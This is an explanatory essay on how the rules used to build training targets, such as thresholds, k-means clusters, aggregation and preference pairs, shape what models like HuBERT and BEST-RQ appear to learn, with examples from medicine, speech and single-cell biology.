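# How the construction of a training target shapes what a model appears to have learned

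## How training targets are built and what they leave out

In supervised machine learning, a model learns to predict a target, or label, for each input, such as whether a patient has high blood pressure or which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Often nobody has measured the target directly, so someone has to construct it from other data, and there is usually more than one way to do that.

For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they construct prediction targets. One, working on university admissions, suggested predicting whether a student's college grade average would exceed 3.0, because other teams had used that threshold. Another wanted to predict "work ethic", which schools don't record, and defined it as the gap between a student's grades and the grades one would expect from their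 test scores. A third worked with a vet through 20 to 30 revisions of which animals in a database counted as having a disease, and accepted that about 10% of the labels would still be wrong. None of these targets existed until someone wrote a rule for it. The interviews can't show how common each practice is, because the sample was small and came from the researchers' own professional networks.

X is the model's input, and Y is the raw record of measurements, ratings or individual votes. A construction rule g, with all its settings, turns Y into the target, T = g(Y). In the admissions case, Y is the grade average, g checks whether it exceeds 3.0, and T is yes or no. Researchers then train a model to predict T from X. They may examine the trained model with a probe, a simple model fitted to its internal activations to find out whether some piece of information can be read from them. Finally,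 they score the model on a test, whose labels usually come from the same g.

### Three ways to build a target

Discretisation replaces a continuous or many-valued quantity with a few classes. For example, the 2025 American guideline diagnoses hypertension from a blood pressure of 130/80 upwards, and the European guidelines of 2023 and 2024 from 140/90, so a patient at 135/85 has hypertension only under the American guideline. Kanbay, Copur and colleagues (2026), comparing the guidelines for a European kidney-medicine group, note that they mostly agree on whom to treat with drugs. But a model trained on the diagnosis still depends on which threshold was used to label its data, and the choice changes many labels. *Prevalence Rates of Arterial Hypertension According to the Threshold Criteria*, a Spanish study, found that 30.9% of adults had hypertension under the higher threshold and 54.9% under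 the lower.

Where the line is drawn can also change what a researcher reports. Ballena-Caicedo and Vera-Ponce (2026), in *Trends in the hypertension care cascade under dual guideline criteria in Peru*, applied both definitions to survey records of 238,738 adults from 2014 to 2024. Hypertension rose by 1.9% a year under the 130/80 definition but showed no significant trend under 140/90. That alone doesn't show that the two trends differed, but the share of undiagnosed people whose readings lay between the two lines also grew, by 2.9% a year, so the definitions were increasingly giving people different labels.

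Clustering groups data points by similarity. Suppose a clothing maker measures the height and chest of ten thousand people to design sizes. The standard method, k-means, needs the number of groups, k, in advance. It places k centres among the data, assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its people, and repeats until the assignments settle. With k = 3 the maker gets small, medium and large. With k = 4 the boundaries move, and some people who shared a size no longer do. Switching height from centimetres to inches while leaving chest in centimetres changes the relative distances between people, which can also change the groups. So can a different random start.

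Aggregation combines several ratings, criteria or raters into one label or score. A course mark, for example, combines exam and coursework results. One student gets 80 in the exam and 50 for coursework, and another gets 60 and 75. The second student is ahead, 67.5 to 65, if the two parts count equally, but the first is ahead, 71 to 64.5, if the exam counts for 70%.

A choice of target is arbitrary here if another choice would have been as defensible. Arbitrary choices can still be careful ones, and committees of cardiologists support both blood pressure thresholds. Lenders make a similar choice when they decide how many months of missed payments count as a "default". *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) gives this example, along with a formal measure of how many decisions change with the target. Some choices are worse than the alternatives, and so are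 not arbitrary in this sense. The same paper describes a US health system that used predicted cost to select patients for extra care. Black patients incur lower costs than White patients with the same needs, so the score ranked healthier White patients ahead of sicker Black patients. A direct measure of illness would have avoided much of this.

### What the loss rewards

Training adjusts a model to lower its loss, a penalty for bad predictions. For classification this is typically log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. Suppose that 70% of a group of inputs the model can't distinguish have T = 1. The model gets the lowest average loss on this group, 0.61, by predicting the true frequency of 0.7. Predicting 0.5 gives an average loss of 0.69, and predicting 0.9 gives 0.76.

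Log loss belongs to a family that statisticians call strictly proper scoring rules, which Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, review. The expected penalty under such a rule is lowest exactly when the forecast equals the true distribution of the outcome given the input. In the notation above, with q for the model's prediction:

E[−log q(T | X)] is smallest when q(T | X) = P(T | X).

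Y enters this expression only through T. If two worlds have different raw records but the same inputs and targets, every possible model has the same loss in both. Two training runs started from the same seed, one in each world, will match at every step and produce the same network. More data of this kind does not help, because it only adds pairs of X and T. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies a related problem, in which a system infers what people value from their choices or demonstrations. It shows that several different reward functions can fit the data equally well, even when the data is infinite.

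Real training falls short of the ideal minimum, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules favour different models when data is finite. The architecture and training procedure also help determine the resulting model, but neither has access to the part of Y that g removed.

### One additive score, three rules

A small example makes the loss of information concrete. Two yes/no features, A and B, determine a score:

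Y = 40 + 15A + 30B

Only four cases are possible. The table gives the target that three different cuts produce, with 1 for scores above the cut.

| A | B | Y | Cut at 50 | Cut at 60 | Cut at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| yes | no | 55 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| no | yes | 70 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| yes | yes | 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | | **Rule** | A or B | B alone | A and B |

If we train one model on each column and all three reach perfect accuracy, the first would appear to have learned that either feature is enough, the second that A is irrelevant, and the third that the features work only in combination. These descriptions fit the models' behaviour but are wrong about Y, since A adds 15 points whatever B is.

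Even a better analyst could not recover the score from the 60 column, because the column would be the same if A were worth any amount between −10 and 20 points. The labels therefore do not show whether A raises or lowers the score.

Geneticists have found the same effect in real data. In *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) tested for interactions between sex and polygenic scores, which add up many small genetic effects on a trait. Any non-linear rescaling of an additive quantity creates interactions, given enough data to detect them. In UK Biobank, a large health database, genes appeared to affect height differently in men and women (p = 2 × 10⁻²⁹), but on a logarithmic scale the difference was not significant (p = 0.09). Of 188 significant interactions with sex across 32 traits, 46% disappeared under some power transformation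 and 23% under a plain logarithm, and these are all less crude rescalings than a cut.

Some interactions survive any order-preserving change of scale. One is exclusive or, where A raises the outcome when B is absent and lowers it when B is present. Most of the sex differences for testosterone held up on every scale that Costantino and colleagues tried. If a target is made by cutting a score at a single threshold, a model that has learned exclusive or must have found a real interaction. But a target based on a band can produce exclusive or from the same additive score. If scores between 50 and 80 are labeled "in range" and the rest "out of range", the four cases become 0, 1, 1, 0.

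The example also exaggerates the effect of the cutoff, because its scores contain no noise. If we add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10 to Y and cut at 60 again, the chance of a positive label is 2%, 31%, 84% and 99% for the four cases. A model that minimises log loss has to reproduce those probabilities, so it has to use A as well as B, and its probabilities put the four cases back in their original order. If we then convert the probabilities to yes or no at 50%, B alone determines the answer again. How much of Y a trained model appears to retain therefore depends partly on whether we look at its probabilities or only at its yes-or-no answers.

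### What the network still carries

"What did the model learn?" can mean several questions. One is what the target rewards, which for the noiseless model with the cut at 60 is only B. Another is what information from the input remains in the network. A was in the input, so a probe may well find it.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help with the task. A probe then classified new sentences by tense from the networks' internal representations. For one network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for the same architecture trained on an equal amount of mixed-tense data and 50% for guessing. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word representations that the networks started with. When the networks started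 with random ones, accuracy was about 63%, again with hardly any difference between the two kinds of training data. In a separate task with artificial strings, a probe could even detect a letter that the researchers had inserted at random, though less well in smaller networks.

Training does make unused information harder to decode. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image networks to classify pictures by shape, texture or colour, with the other features irrelevant. Probes read the irrelevant features less accurately than they had before training, but still better than chance. Even before training, on pictures of large letters made up of small letters, a probe identified either letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing. Finding A in the cut-at-60 model would therefore mean little without the same probe on an untrained copy.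 Even with that comparison, the probe would show only that A is present, not that the model uses it, and it would not reveal the 15 points.

A feature's absence from a model's output is only weak evidence that the model lacks it. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) partly recovered a feature that had disappeared from a small network's output by restoring a single parameter. Among the models that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares, only those with an explicit penalty for keeping irrelevant information consistently removed it.

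### What a test can detect

Each of the three perfect models scores 100% on a test that uses its own cut. If the four cases are equally common, the "A or B" model scores 75% on labels from the cut at 60 and 50% on labels from the cut at 80. These scores measure how often the rules agree, but give no reason to prefer one cut. A test that uses the training rule can show only whether a model learned that rule. Using the same rule for training and testing is nonetheless normal. *Negative Ontology of True Target for Machine Learning* (2026) describes evaluation and learning as "intrinsically coupled", with the same constructed targets used for both.

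Guerdan and colleagues interviewed a data scientist whose model predicted the results of coeliac disease tests with good accuracy. The team then learned that doctors had ordered the test only for patients who already looked ill, while the model was meant for everyone who came to the clinic. They found no remedy and dropped the project. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) examines the same problem in heart patients. When patients have labels only because someone chose to test them, a model's accuracy on those patients can be a poor guide to its accuracy on the rest. Guerdan and colleagues also interviewed a data scientist who had built an essay grader that did well on the field's usual measure of agreement but almost never gave top marks. The measure did not reveal this problem, which came to light when students resubmitted the same essay 30 to 60 times to try to get a perfect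 score.

### Preference data

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for chatbots in three steps: collect human preferences, train a reward model on them, then train the chatbot to score well on the reward model without moving too far from its starting point. The preferences usually come as preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt, with one marked chosen and the other rejected. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number as the answer's score. The usual way to train it, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), is to raise the scores of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. This method uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Direct preference optimisation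 (DPO) trains the chatbot directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

Y is whatever the raters supplied, and g is the rule that picks the chosen answer. Suppose one answer gets 5 for helpfulness and 3 for accuracy, and another gets 3 and 4. A rule that averages the ratings picks the first answer, while one that puts accuracy first picks the second. The finished pair doesn't include the ratings or show that the decision was close. In RLHF, a reward model learns from such pairs, and the chatbot is then trained to score well on the reward model. The chatbot is therefore shaped indirectly by g, and also by any errors the reward model has added. DPO trains the chatbot on the pairs without a separate reward model, but g still determines which answer in each pair is the chosen one.

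## Speech models trained to predict k-means clusters

Speech recordings are plentiful, but transcripts are slow and expensive to make. Self-supervised learning instead computes a training target from the recording itself. *HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte et al., 2021) uses k-means to build this target, and many later speech models follow its design.

The model is trained without transcripts or a list of speech sounds, but researchers who probe it afterwards find information about speech sounds, words and speakers in its layers. Some of these findings may depend on the choices made in clustering the data to produce the training targets.

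### How HuBERT makes its targets

The first round starts from mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a compact description of the sound spectrum long used in speech recognition. Each short slice of sound, or frame, is represented by 39 numbers, which are 13 coefficients and their first and second rates of change. K-means sorts the frames from 960 hours of English audiobooks into 100 clusters, and each frame's cluster number becomes its target.

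The network's first layers turn the raw sound wave into one vector for every 20 milliseconds, and the training procedure hides random stretches of ten vectors at a time. Twelve transformer layers then combine information from across the recording. For each hidden vector, the network gives each of the 100 clusters a probability, and the loss is the log loss on these predictions. To do well, the network has to infer from the surrounding sound what the hidden stretch probably contained.

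After 250,000 updates, Hsu and colleagues replaced the targets. They fed recordings through the trained network and ran k-means with 500 clusters on the activations of its sixth transformer layer. (ClusterFit, an image method in a later section, similarly re-clusters a network's features.) They then trained a new network from scratch for 400,000 updates on the new cluster numbers. To turn this network into a speech recogniser, they replaced its output layer and trained it further on transcribed speech, a step called fine-tuning.

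In the previous section's notation, Y is the full recording, X is the same recording with gaps, and g is the choice of features plus k-means. The starting feature, the number of clusters, the layer and the number of rounds are settings of g.

### Fifty, one hundred or five hundred clusters

Hsu and colleagues measured how closely the clusters match phones, the individual sounds of speech, such as the "sh" in "ship". (Phonemes are the classes of phones that a language treats as the same sound, and speech papers often use the two words interchangeably.) Their main measure, phone-normalised mutual information (PNMI), is the share of the uncertainty about a frame's phone that disappears once we know its cluster:

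PNMI = 1 − H(phone | cluster) / H(phone)

H is entropy, the average uncertainty. With four equally common phones, H(phone) is 2 bits. Clusters that only separate two of the phones from the other two leave 1 bit of uncertainty, so their PNMI is 0.5. Clusters that carry no information about the phone score 0, and clusters that always identify it score 1. Splitting a cluster can never lower the score, so PNMI favours a large k. Because the phone labels came from transcripts, the measure avoids a circularity that causes false discoveries in biology when researchers test clusters on the same data that produced them.

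Clustering layer 6 features instead of MFCCs more than doubled PNMI with both 100 and 500 clusters. Across ten k-means runs per setting, the standard deviation of PNMI was at most 0.012. Random initialization therefore has little effect on how well the clusters match phones overall, although two runs with equal scores could still produce different cluster boundaries.

To test how the targets affect a finished recogniser, the team trained networks for 100,000 updates and fine-tuned them on ten hours of transcribed speech. The table gives word error rates on a set of difficult recordings, counting wrong, missing and extra words per hundred spoken. The last three columns differ in which frames counted towards the loss.

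| Source of targets | Clusters | PNMI | Hidden frames only | Hidden and visible | Visible frames only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFCCs | 50 | 0.227 | 18.7 | 31.1 | 94.6 |
| MFCCs | 100 | 0.243 | 17.9 | 29.6 | 96.4 |
| MFCCs | 500 | 0.276 | 18.4 | 33.4 | 97.7 |
| Layer 6, first-round network | 500 | 0.637 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 23.3 |
| Layer 9, second-round network | 500 | 0.704 | 10.8 | 11.6 | 13.8 |
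| Supervised recogniser | 8,976 | 0.809 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 9.8 |

Raising k from 50 to 500 in the three MFCC rows steadily increased PNMI but made little difference to word error with hidden frames, which stayed near 18% and was lowest for the middle value. Longer training narrowed the gap between 50 and 100 clusters from 0.8 points after 100,000 updates to 0.1 after 800,000, when the error rates were 11.8% and 11.7%. Layer-6 clusters gave about the same error after only 100,000 updates, but getting them requires training another network first.

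The choice of which frames counted toward the training loss mattered far more. When only visible frames counted, training on MFCC clusters led to a word error rate above 94%. The network can predict a visible frame's cluster from the sound of that frame alone, so it learns to imitate k-means. To predict a hidden frame's cluster, it has to learn which sounds tend to occur together, and the MFCC clusters were good enough for that. Training on visible frames also worked well when the labels came from a supervised recogniser. How much harm a rough target does therefore depends on the task in which the model has to predict it.

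### Changing the feature, the layer and k

Hsu and colleagues tested their choices on speech recognition. *Exploring Prediction Targets in Masked Pre-Training for Speech Foundation Models* (2024) compares targets on three tasks: recognising phonemes, identifying the speaker, and separating a voice from other sounds. The network stays frozen, and a small model for each task takes the outputs of the network's layers as input.

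The usual recipe starts from MFCCs and clusters layer 9 of the second-round network into 500 groups. With this recipe, phoneme error fell from 8.7% in the first round to 5.4% in the second and 4.7% in the third, and did not improve in a fourth. The comparisons below therefore use third-round networks, except where the starting feature needed more rounds. Each of the other rows changes one setting of the usual recipe.

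| Target | Phoneme error (%) | Speaker accuracy (%) | Separation gain (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual recipe | 4.72 | 81.8 | 9.59 |
| Start from a network that predicts spectrograms | 4.92 | 81.8 | 9.75 |
| Start from an untrained network (six rounds) | 5.11 | 80.0 | 9.92 |
| Cluster layer 3 | 5.99 | 83.3 | 9.77 |
| Cluster layer 5 | 5.38 | 82.5 | 9.70 |
| Cluster layer 7 | 5.01 | 82.0 | 9.54 |
| Cluster layer 11 | 4.70 | 82.2 | 9.58 |
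| 100 clusters | 4.78 | 83.7 | 9.66 |
| 2,500 clusters | 4.47 | 83.0 | 9.59 |
| 5,000 clusters | 4.31 | 81.4 | 9.63 |
| 10,000 clusters | 4.16 | 81.0 | 9.64 |
| 25,000 clusters | 3.90 | 81.3 | 9.64 |

The starting feature had a surprisingly small effect. Clusters from a randomly initialised network came close to MFCCs in phoneme recognition, though they took six rounds instead of three, and they gave the best separation of all. The untrained network processed real recordings, and similar sounds produce similar activations even when the weights are random, so its clusters were a crude sorting of sounds that later rounds could improve.

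Targets from layer 3 gave better speaker identification than targets from layer 9, but layer 9 gave a phoneme error about a fifth lower. The study reports one figure per setting, without repeated seeds, and speaker accuracy varies by one or two points between neighbouring values of k for no obvious reason. A 1.5-point difference between two layers would therefore be weak evidence by itself, but speaker accuracy falls steadily from layer 3 through layers 5 and 7 to layer 9.

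Phoneme error kept falling as the number of clusters increased, up to 25,000, although English has only about 40 phonemes. The proposed explanation is that small clusters capture how neighbouring sounds alter each other. The error results are compatible with HuBERT's own ablation, because in both studies going from 100 to 500 clusters changed almost nothing.

Targets can also be too detailed for some tasks. The study added codes that describe what the cluster number leaves out about the sound. One extra code per frame improved results on all three tasks. With three, phoneme error rose to 7.1% and speaker accuracy fell to 76.3%, but separation improved to 9.92 dB, because a system that has to remove noise benefits from targets that describe it.

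Labrak, Dufour and Rouvier (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Discrete Unit Representations in Speech Language Modeling Pre-training*, recommend using no more than 1,000 clusters. They trained small language models to predict the next cluster label in a recording. The clusters aligned well with phonemes, but the models' score was their log loss on the cluster labels, which depends on k, the number of clusters. Guessing uniformly gives a loss of 4.8 with 125 clusters and 8.5 with 5,000.

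Dividing each loss by the loss from guessing is a crude correction, but it changes the ranking. For the smallest language model with the best-performing speech encoder, the 1,000-cluster vocabulary moves from fourth place to first, though those with 2,500 and 5,000 clusters still come last. Some of the apparent advantage of small vocabularies therefore comes from scoring each model against its own target.

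### Targets from a random projection

K-means clusters at least reflect how the data group together. In BEST-RQ, the method of Chiu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Random-Projection Quantizer for Speech Recognition*, even the dividing lines are random. Before training, they drew a matrix A and a list of vectors c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on, called a codebook, and never changed either. For a stretch of sound with spectrum x, the target is the number i that makes

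‖ cᵢ/‖cᵢ‖ − Ax/‖Ax‖ ‖

as small as possible. In words, the matrix compresses the spectrum to 16 numbers, and the target is the codebook entry that points in the most similar direction. The codebook had 8,192 entries. As in HuBERT, the network then predicts the targets of hidden stretches.

BEST-RQ is the strongest evidence from speech that a network can learn useful structure from an arbitrary target. After pre-training on a large collection of audiobooks and fine-tuning on 960 hours of transcribed speech, BEST-RQ got 2.7% of words wrong on difficult recordings, compared with 2.8% for w2v-BERT, a model of the same size that learns its targets.

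Chiu and colleagues also compared the random codes with codes from a network trained to compress and reconstruct sound. As the only input to a small speech recogniser, the random codes gave 58% word error on clean recordings and the trained codes 18%, so the random codes had lost much more of the information needed to recognise words. They then used the same codes as pre-training targets, and both led to 1.6% word error. The trained codes were better with little pre-training data, but the gap closed as the data grew.

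Poor codes can be good targets because the model's input is the sound itself, and the codes only have to be useful to predict. In BEST-RQ, "random" describes how the researchers drew the boundaries between codes. The rule is fixed after that, and similar sounds tend to get the same code. If the researchers had instead drawn a new number for every frame, regardless of its sound, nothing in the recording would have helped to predict it, and the network could have learned only how common each number was. BEST-RQ also works on a spectrum whose frequency scale imitates human hearing, so the method still uses some knowledge about sound.

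Later experiments give a rough estimate of how much a better target helps. In *Enhancing BEST-RQ Pseudo-Label Quality through Online Refinement for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) fitted the projection and codebook to the data and added a second codebook based on the network's middle layers. The table shows word error on difficult recordings.

| Transcribed speech | No pre-training | Random targets | Refined targets |
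|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 14.7 | 10.1 | 8.8 |
| 10 hours | 39.2 | 12.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 hour | 93.0 | 16.9 | 14.8 |

Random targets achieved 78% of the total improvement with 100 hours of transcripts and 97% with one hour. These figures somewhat overstate how well random targets work, because Xu and colleagues tried five random seeds for the original method and kept the best.

The choice of random codebook affects the results, especially with small datasets, as Chiu and colleagues had noticed. Predicting several random codebooks at once helps. Baumann, Wagner and colleagues (*Optimized Self-supervised Training with BEST-RQ for Speech Recognition*, 2025) reduced word error from 19.5% to 17.3% in small-scale tests by using six codebooks instead of one. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, six random codebooks did as well as a single one fitted to the data, with a word error of 9.2%. Codebooks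 that started out different became much more alike once fitted to the data, and adding more fitted codebooks brought almost no gain. This suggests that several random codebooks help because each one keeps distinctions that the others miss.

*Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ for Speech Representation Learning* (Khan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gave more weight to whichever of four codebooks the network predicted worst. The average word error rate across five languages was 10.4% without pre-training, 9.3% with one codebook, 8.9% with four equally weighted codebooks and 8.4% with the best weighting. Nearly all the benefit of the single codebook came from Portuguese, which had only 161 hours of transcribed speech. English, with 4,000 hours, stayed at 8.0%.

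BEST-RQ has also become a practical tool, mainly because it takes little compute. In *Open Implementation and Study of BEST-RQ for Speech Processing* (Whetten, Parcollet and colleagues, 2024), it matched wav2vec 2.0, another standard speech model, on four tasks with less than half the training time. *ViP-VL* (2026) applies the method to Vietnamese, and *BEST-RQ-2* (2026) keeps the frozen random targets but changes the network for general audio. *A Study of Data Selection Strategies for Pre-training Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) uses BEST-RQ as its standard set-up and found that pre-training on 12,600 hours of speech reduced word error by about five points.

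iFlytek's *Spark-Audio 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes BEST-RQ training on up to 13 million hours of audio, but applies the random projection to the output of a speech recogniser that had already learned from 1.5 million transcribed hours. The targets therefore contain a great deal of knowledge about language, so this use of BEST-RQ does not show that arbitrary targets work.

### Shuffling the less likely clusters

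HuBERT and BEST-RQ give each frame a single number. S-JEPA, a more recent speech model, uses a Gaussian mixture model, which is related to k-means but gives each frame a probability for each of 100 clusters. In *Cluster Assignments in Soft Targets Shape Speech Representations*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters which clusters receive the smaller probabilities.

Suppose a frame has probability 0.6 for cluster 12, 0.3 for cluster 47 and 0.1 for cluster 80. The altered target keeps 0.6 on cluster 12 but moves 0.3 and 0.1 to randomly chosen clusters, perhaps 5 and 91. Every frame gets its own shuffle, which stays fixed throughout training. The shuffle preserves the most likely cluster and the set of probability values, and therefore the entropy.

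The team trained a six-layer network on each kind of target for 10,000 updates, using 20 hours of audiobooks. They repeated this with three seeds. Within each seed, both networks started from the same weights and received the same data in the same order, with the same parts hidden. Probes on layers 4, 5 and 6 then measured three things:

- how well a linear model could recover the original smaller probabilities from the network's activations
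- how well it could predict changes in the spectrum over time, after the researchers had removed what the current spectrum, the phone and the most likely cluster already explained
- how often it could identify the phone, out of 39

Testing how well a network recovers the original probabilities favours the network trained on them, so the other two measures matter more. The table shows the advantage of the original targets over the shuffled ones.

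| Measure | Seed A | Seed B | Seed C | Seed A, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller probabilities (reduction in cross-entropy) | 0.0679 | 0.0135 | 0.0402 | 0.0370 |
| Spectral change (gain in R²) | 0.0262 | 0.0247 | 0.0167 | 0.0052 |
| Phone accuracy (gain in percentage points) | 1.55 | 0.12 | 1.07 | 1.77 |

All nine differences in the first three columns favour the original targets, but the gains in phone accuracy are small and uneven, with almost none for seed B. If we treat the three seeds as a sample, the 95% confidence interval includes zero for the gain in phone accuracy (−0.9 to 2.7 points) but not for spectral change (0.010 to 0.035). He and colleagues also report confidence intervals, but theirs cover variation between the 40 test speakers, not between training runs.

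They also trained networks with the original targets on a quarter, half or three quarters of the frames. Every measure tended to improve as that share increased in all three seeds, though the fitted improvement in phone accuracy from none to all was only 0.05 points in seed B.

The last column comes from a follow-up on seed A. Both networks went through S-JEPA's normal second phase, which builds new clusters from each network's own activations, with no shuffling. After 100,000 updates, the advantage in spectral change had mostly disappeared, and the advantage in phone accuracy had grown slightly. This could easily be chance, since it comes from a single seed.

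The shuffle is different for every frame, so two nearly identical sounds can have their smaller probabilities on completely different clusters. Unless the network memorises individual frames, its best prediction is to spread the remaining probability evenly. Besides rearranging the probabilities, the shuffle therefore removes most of the information they carried about which clusters a sound resembles. This makes the experiment good evidence that this information affects what the network learns about sound. Testing whether the particular arrangement matters would require a second clustering that is equally consistent, such as a mixture model fitted from a different start.

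### What a layer-by-layer probe measures

Researchers often fit a separate probe to every layer and report which layer makes some information easiest to read. HuBERT's first experiments gave a reason to treat such reports with caution. Hsu and colleagues clustered the activations of each layer and compared the clusters with phones. The match in the first-round network was best around layer 6 and much worse in the last few layers, while in the second-round network it generally improved towards the top. *Self-Supervised Learning for speech recognition with Intermediate layer supervision* (2021) puts the most phonetic layers at 5 to 8 in the first network and 5 to 12 in the second. Hsu and colleagues suspect that the last layers of the first network had learned to reproduce the poor MFCC labels it was trained on.

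Wav2vec 2.0 also loses phonetic information in its last layers. Some researchers had attributed this to its training objective, in which the network must pick the correct target from a set of distractors. Huo and Dunbar (2025), in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, tested this rival explanation by training a version of HuBERT with that objective alongside the standard version. Both versions went through two rounds of 250,000 updates each. Huo and Dunbar then measured how strongly each layer's activations correlated with phonemes, words and speakers.

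The training round had a large effect, while the objective had almost no effect. With either objective, the correlation with phonemes dropped sharply after layer 9 in first-round networks but not in second-round ones. The correlation with words peaked at layers 6 and 7 in the first round and at layer 9 in the second. Speaker information was highest in the last layers of first-round networks but fell in the last layers of second-round ones. More training alone doesn't explain these differences, because a wav2vec 2.0 model trained for 500,000 updates still resembled the first-round networks.

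Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, found a similar shift with probes. After 250,000 updates in each round, the probes identified phonemes best at layer 5 of the first-round network and layer 9 of the second-round network. The exact layers are uncertain, because each round was run only once and layer 5 led by less than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averages over several layers are more reliable. From the end of the first round to the end of the second, the average phoneme score rose from 0.61 to 0.74 in layers 10 to 12, but only from 0.67 to 0.68 in layers 1 to 3.

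The two networks in this comparison may have differed in learning rate as well as in their targets. HuBERT's learning rate usually falls to zero by the end of each run. If Tanibata and colleagues kept that schedule, their first-round network had completed it at 250,000 updates, but their second-round network, whose run lasted 400,000, had not. Huo and Dunbar avoided this problem by making all their HuBERT runs equally long, and found the same pattern.

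Other results from the same probes hardly depend on the targets. Absolute pitch was easiest to read from layer 1 at every stage of both rounds. A probe for the boundaries between phones scored at least 0.65 after 100 updates and 0.76 at the end of HuBERT's training, so most of the final score reflects the input and the architecture. The score for phoneme identity rose from 0.18 to 0.76, so the network had to learn it.

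*Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information* (2023) tests networks for aspiration, the puff of air that distinguishes the "p" in "pin" from the one in "spin". A HuBERT network trained on non-speech audio scored almost perfectly, as did one trained on speech, while the transformer layers of an untrained network did far worse. The test covers only one contrast between sounds, but it shows that a network can do well on a phonetic probe without having learned anything specific to speech.

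An untrained network is also a useful comparison when a trained model seems to lack some information. In *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* (2024), probes identified speakers less accurately from the late layers of wav2vec 2.0 than from those of a network with random weights. Training had made speakers harder to identify from those layers, even though the audio contained the information.

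If a probe finds phoneme identity in HuBERT but fails on an untrained copy, it is therefore detecting something that training drew out of the audio. This finding is unlikely to depend on the exact clustering, since targets built from MFCCs, an untrained network and a random projection all led to models that recognise speech well. But the layer where phoneme information peaks, and how much speaker information remains near the top, depend heavily on the recipe, so a claim that HuBERT "represents phonemes in layer 9" holds only for a particular round of clustering. It is still unclear which part of the recipe moves the peak, because the second round changes the features and also raises the number of clusters from 100 to 500, and neither Huo and Dunbar nor Tanibata and colleagues varied the two separately.

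## Cell types defined by clustering gene expression

HuBERT's clusters only have to be useful for training, so they don't need to match real categories of sound. Biologists, however, cluster cells by which genes are active in them and often treat the clusters as real cell types, including types that nobody had described before.

The data come from single-cell RNA sequencing, which counts some of the RNA molecules that active genes produce, covering thousands of genes in thousands of cells. The table of counts is the raw record Y, and the cell-type name is the target T. If researchers train a classifier to predict the names from the same counts, its input X contains everything that determined those names.

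### From counts to named types

The usual pipeline has about seven steps, and the analyst has to choose settings at each one.

| Step | Purpose | Main settings |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and normalise | Remove damaged cells, adjust for total count, take logarithms | Quality limits, constant added before the logarithm |
| Select genes | Keep the genes that vary most | Number of genes |
| Reduce dimensions | Summarise the genes in a few combined variables | Method, number of variables |
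| Build a graph | Link each cell to similar cells | Number of neighbours, distance measure |
| Cluster | Find densely linked groups | Algorithm, resolution, seed |
| Find marker genes | List genes that are more active in one cluster than elsewhere | Statistical test, minimum difference, minimum share of cells |
| Name the clusters | Match the markers to known cell types | Reference database, expert judgement |

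At a higher resolution setting, the algorithm divides the cells into more clusters. *Cluster LOCO* (2026), which proposes a measure of how much each gene contributes to a clustering, warns that the choice of algorithm can substantially change which marker genes researchers find.

Published studies also define markers differently. *Single-cell transcriptome atlas unveils transcriptional regulation networks of banana root tips* required a gene to appear in over 40% of a cluster's cells and be at least twice as active there on average. *Immune-dominated cellular heterogeneity and stromal plasticity in keloid infiltrating and hypercellular zones*, a study of scar tissue, required only 10% of cells and a log fold change of 0.25, an increase of roughly a fifth to a quarter. The banana researchers also stained root tissue to see where their markers were active, providing evidence from outside the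 clustered data. Matching markers to a database is a weaker check, because some databases draw on earlier single-cell studies. *Single‐nucleus RNA sequencing reveals ferroptosis as a potential contributor to the pathogenesis*, a study of a brain malformation, used one such database.

### One group split in two

Suppose that the activity of one gene in 200 cells, after normalisation, follows a standard normal distribution. There is only one group. K-means with k = 2 would nevertheless cut the cells into two clusters, close to the middle. The upper half of a standard normal distribution has a mean of about 0.80 and the lower half −0.80, and the standard deviation within each half is about 0.60. An ordinary t-test between the halves therefore gives

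t = 1.60 / (0.60 × √(1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 19

A t value beyond about 2 normally counts as significant, but that threshold applies only when the groups were chosen before looking at the data. Here the cut put every high value in one group and every low value in the other. More data makes the problem worse, because t grows with the square root of the number of cells and would be near 190 with 20,000 cells.

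A classifier trained on the two halves would almost perfectly sort new cells labelled using the same cut, but the gene it relies on is a marker only for which side of the cut a cell falls on.

Clustering half of the cells and testing the other half fails for the same reason. The cells in the second half still have to be assigned to clusters, and the assignment uses their gene activity. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, simulated this procedure on data without groups and still got far too many small p-values. According to *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review, this point still causes confusion in the scientific literature.

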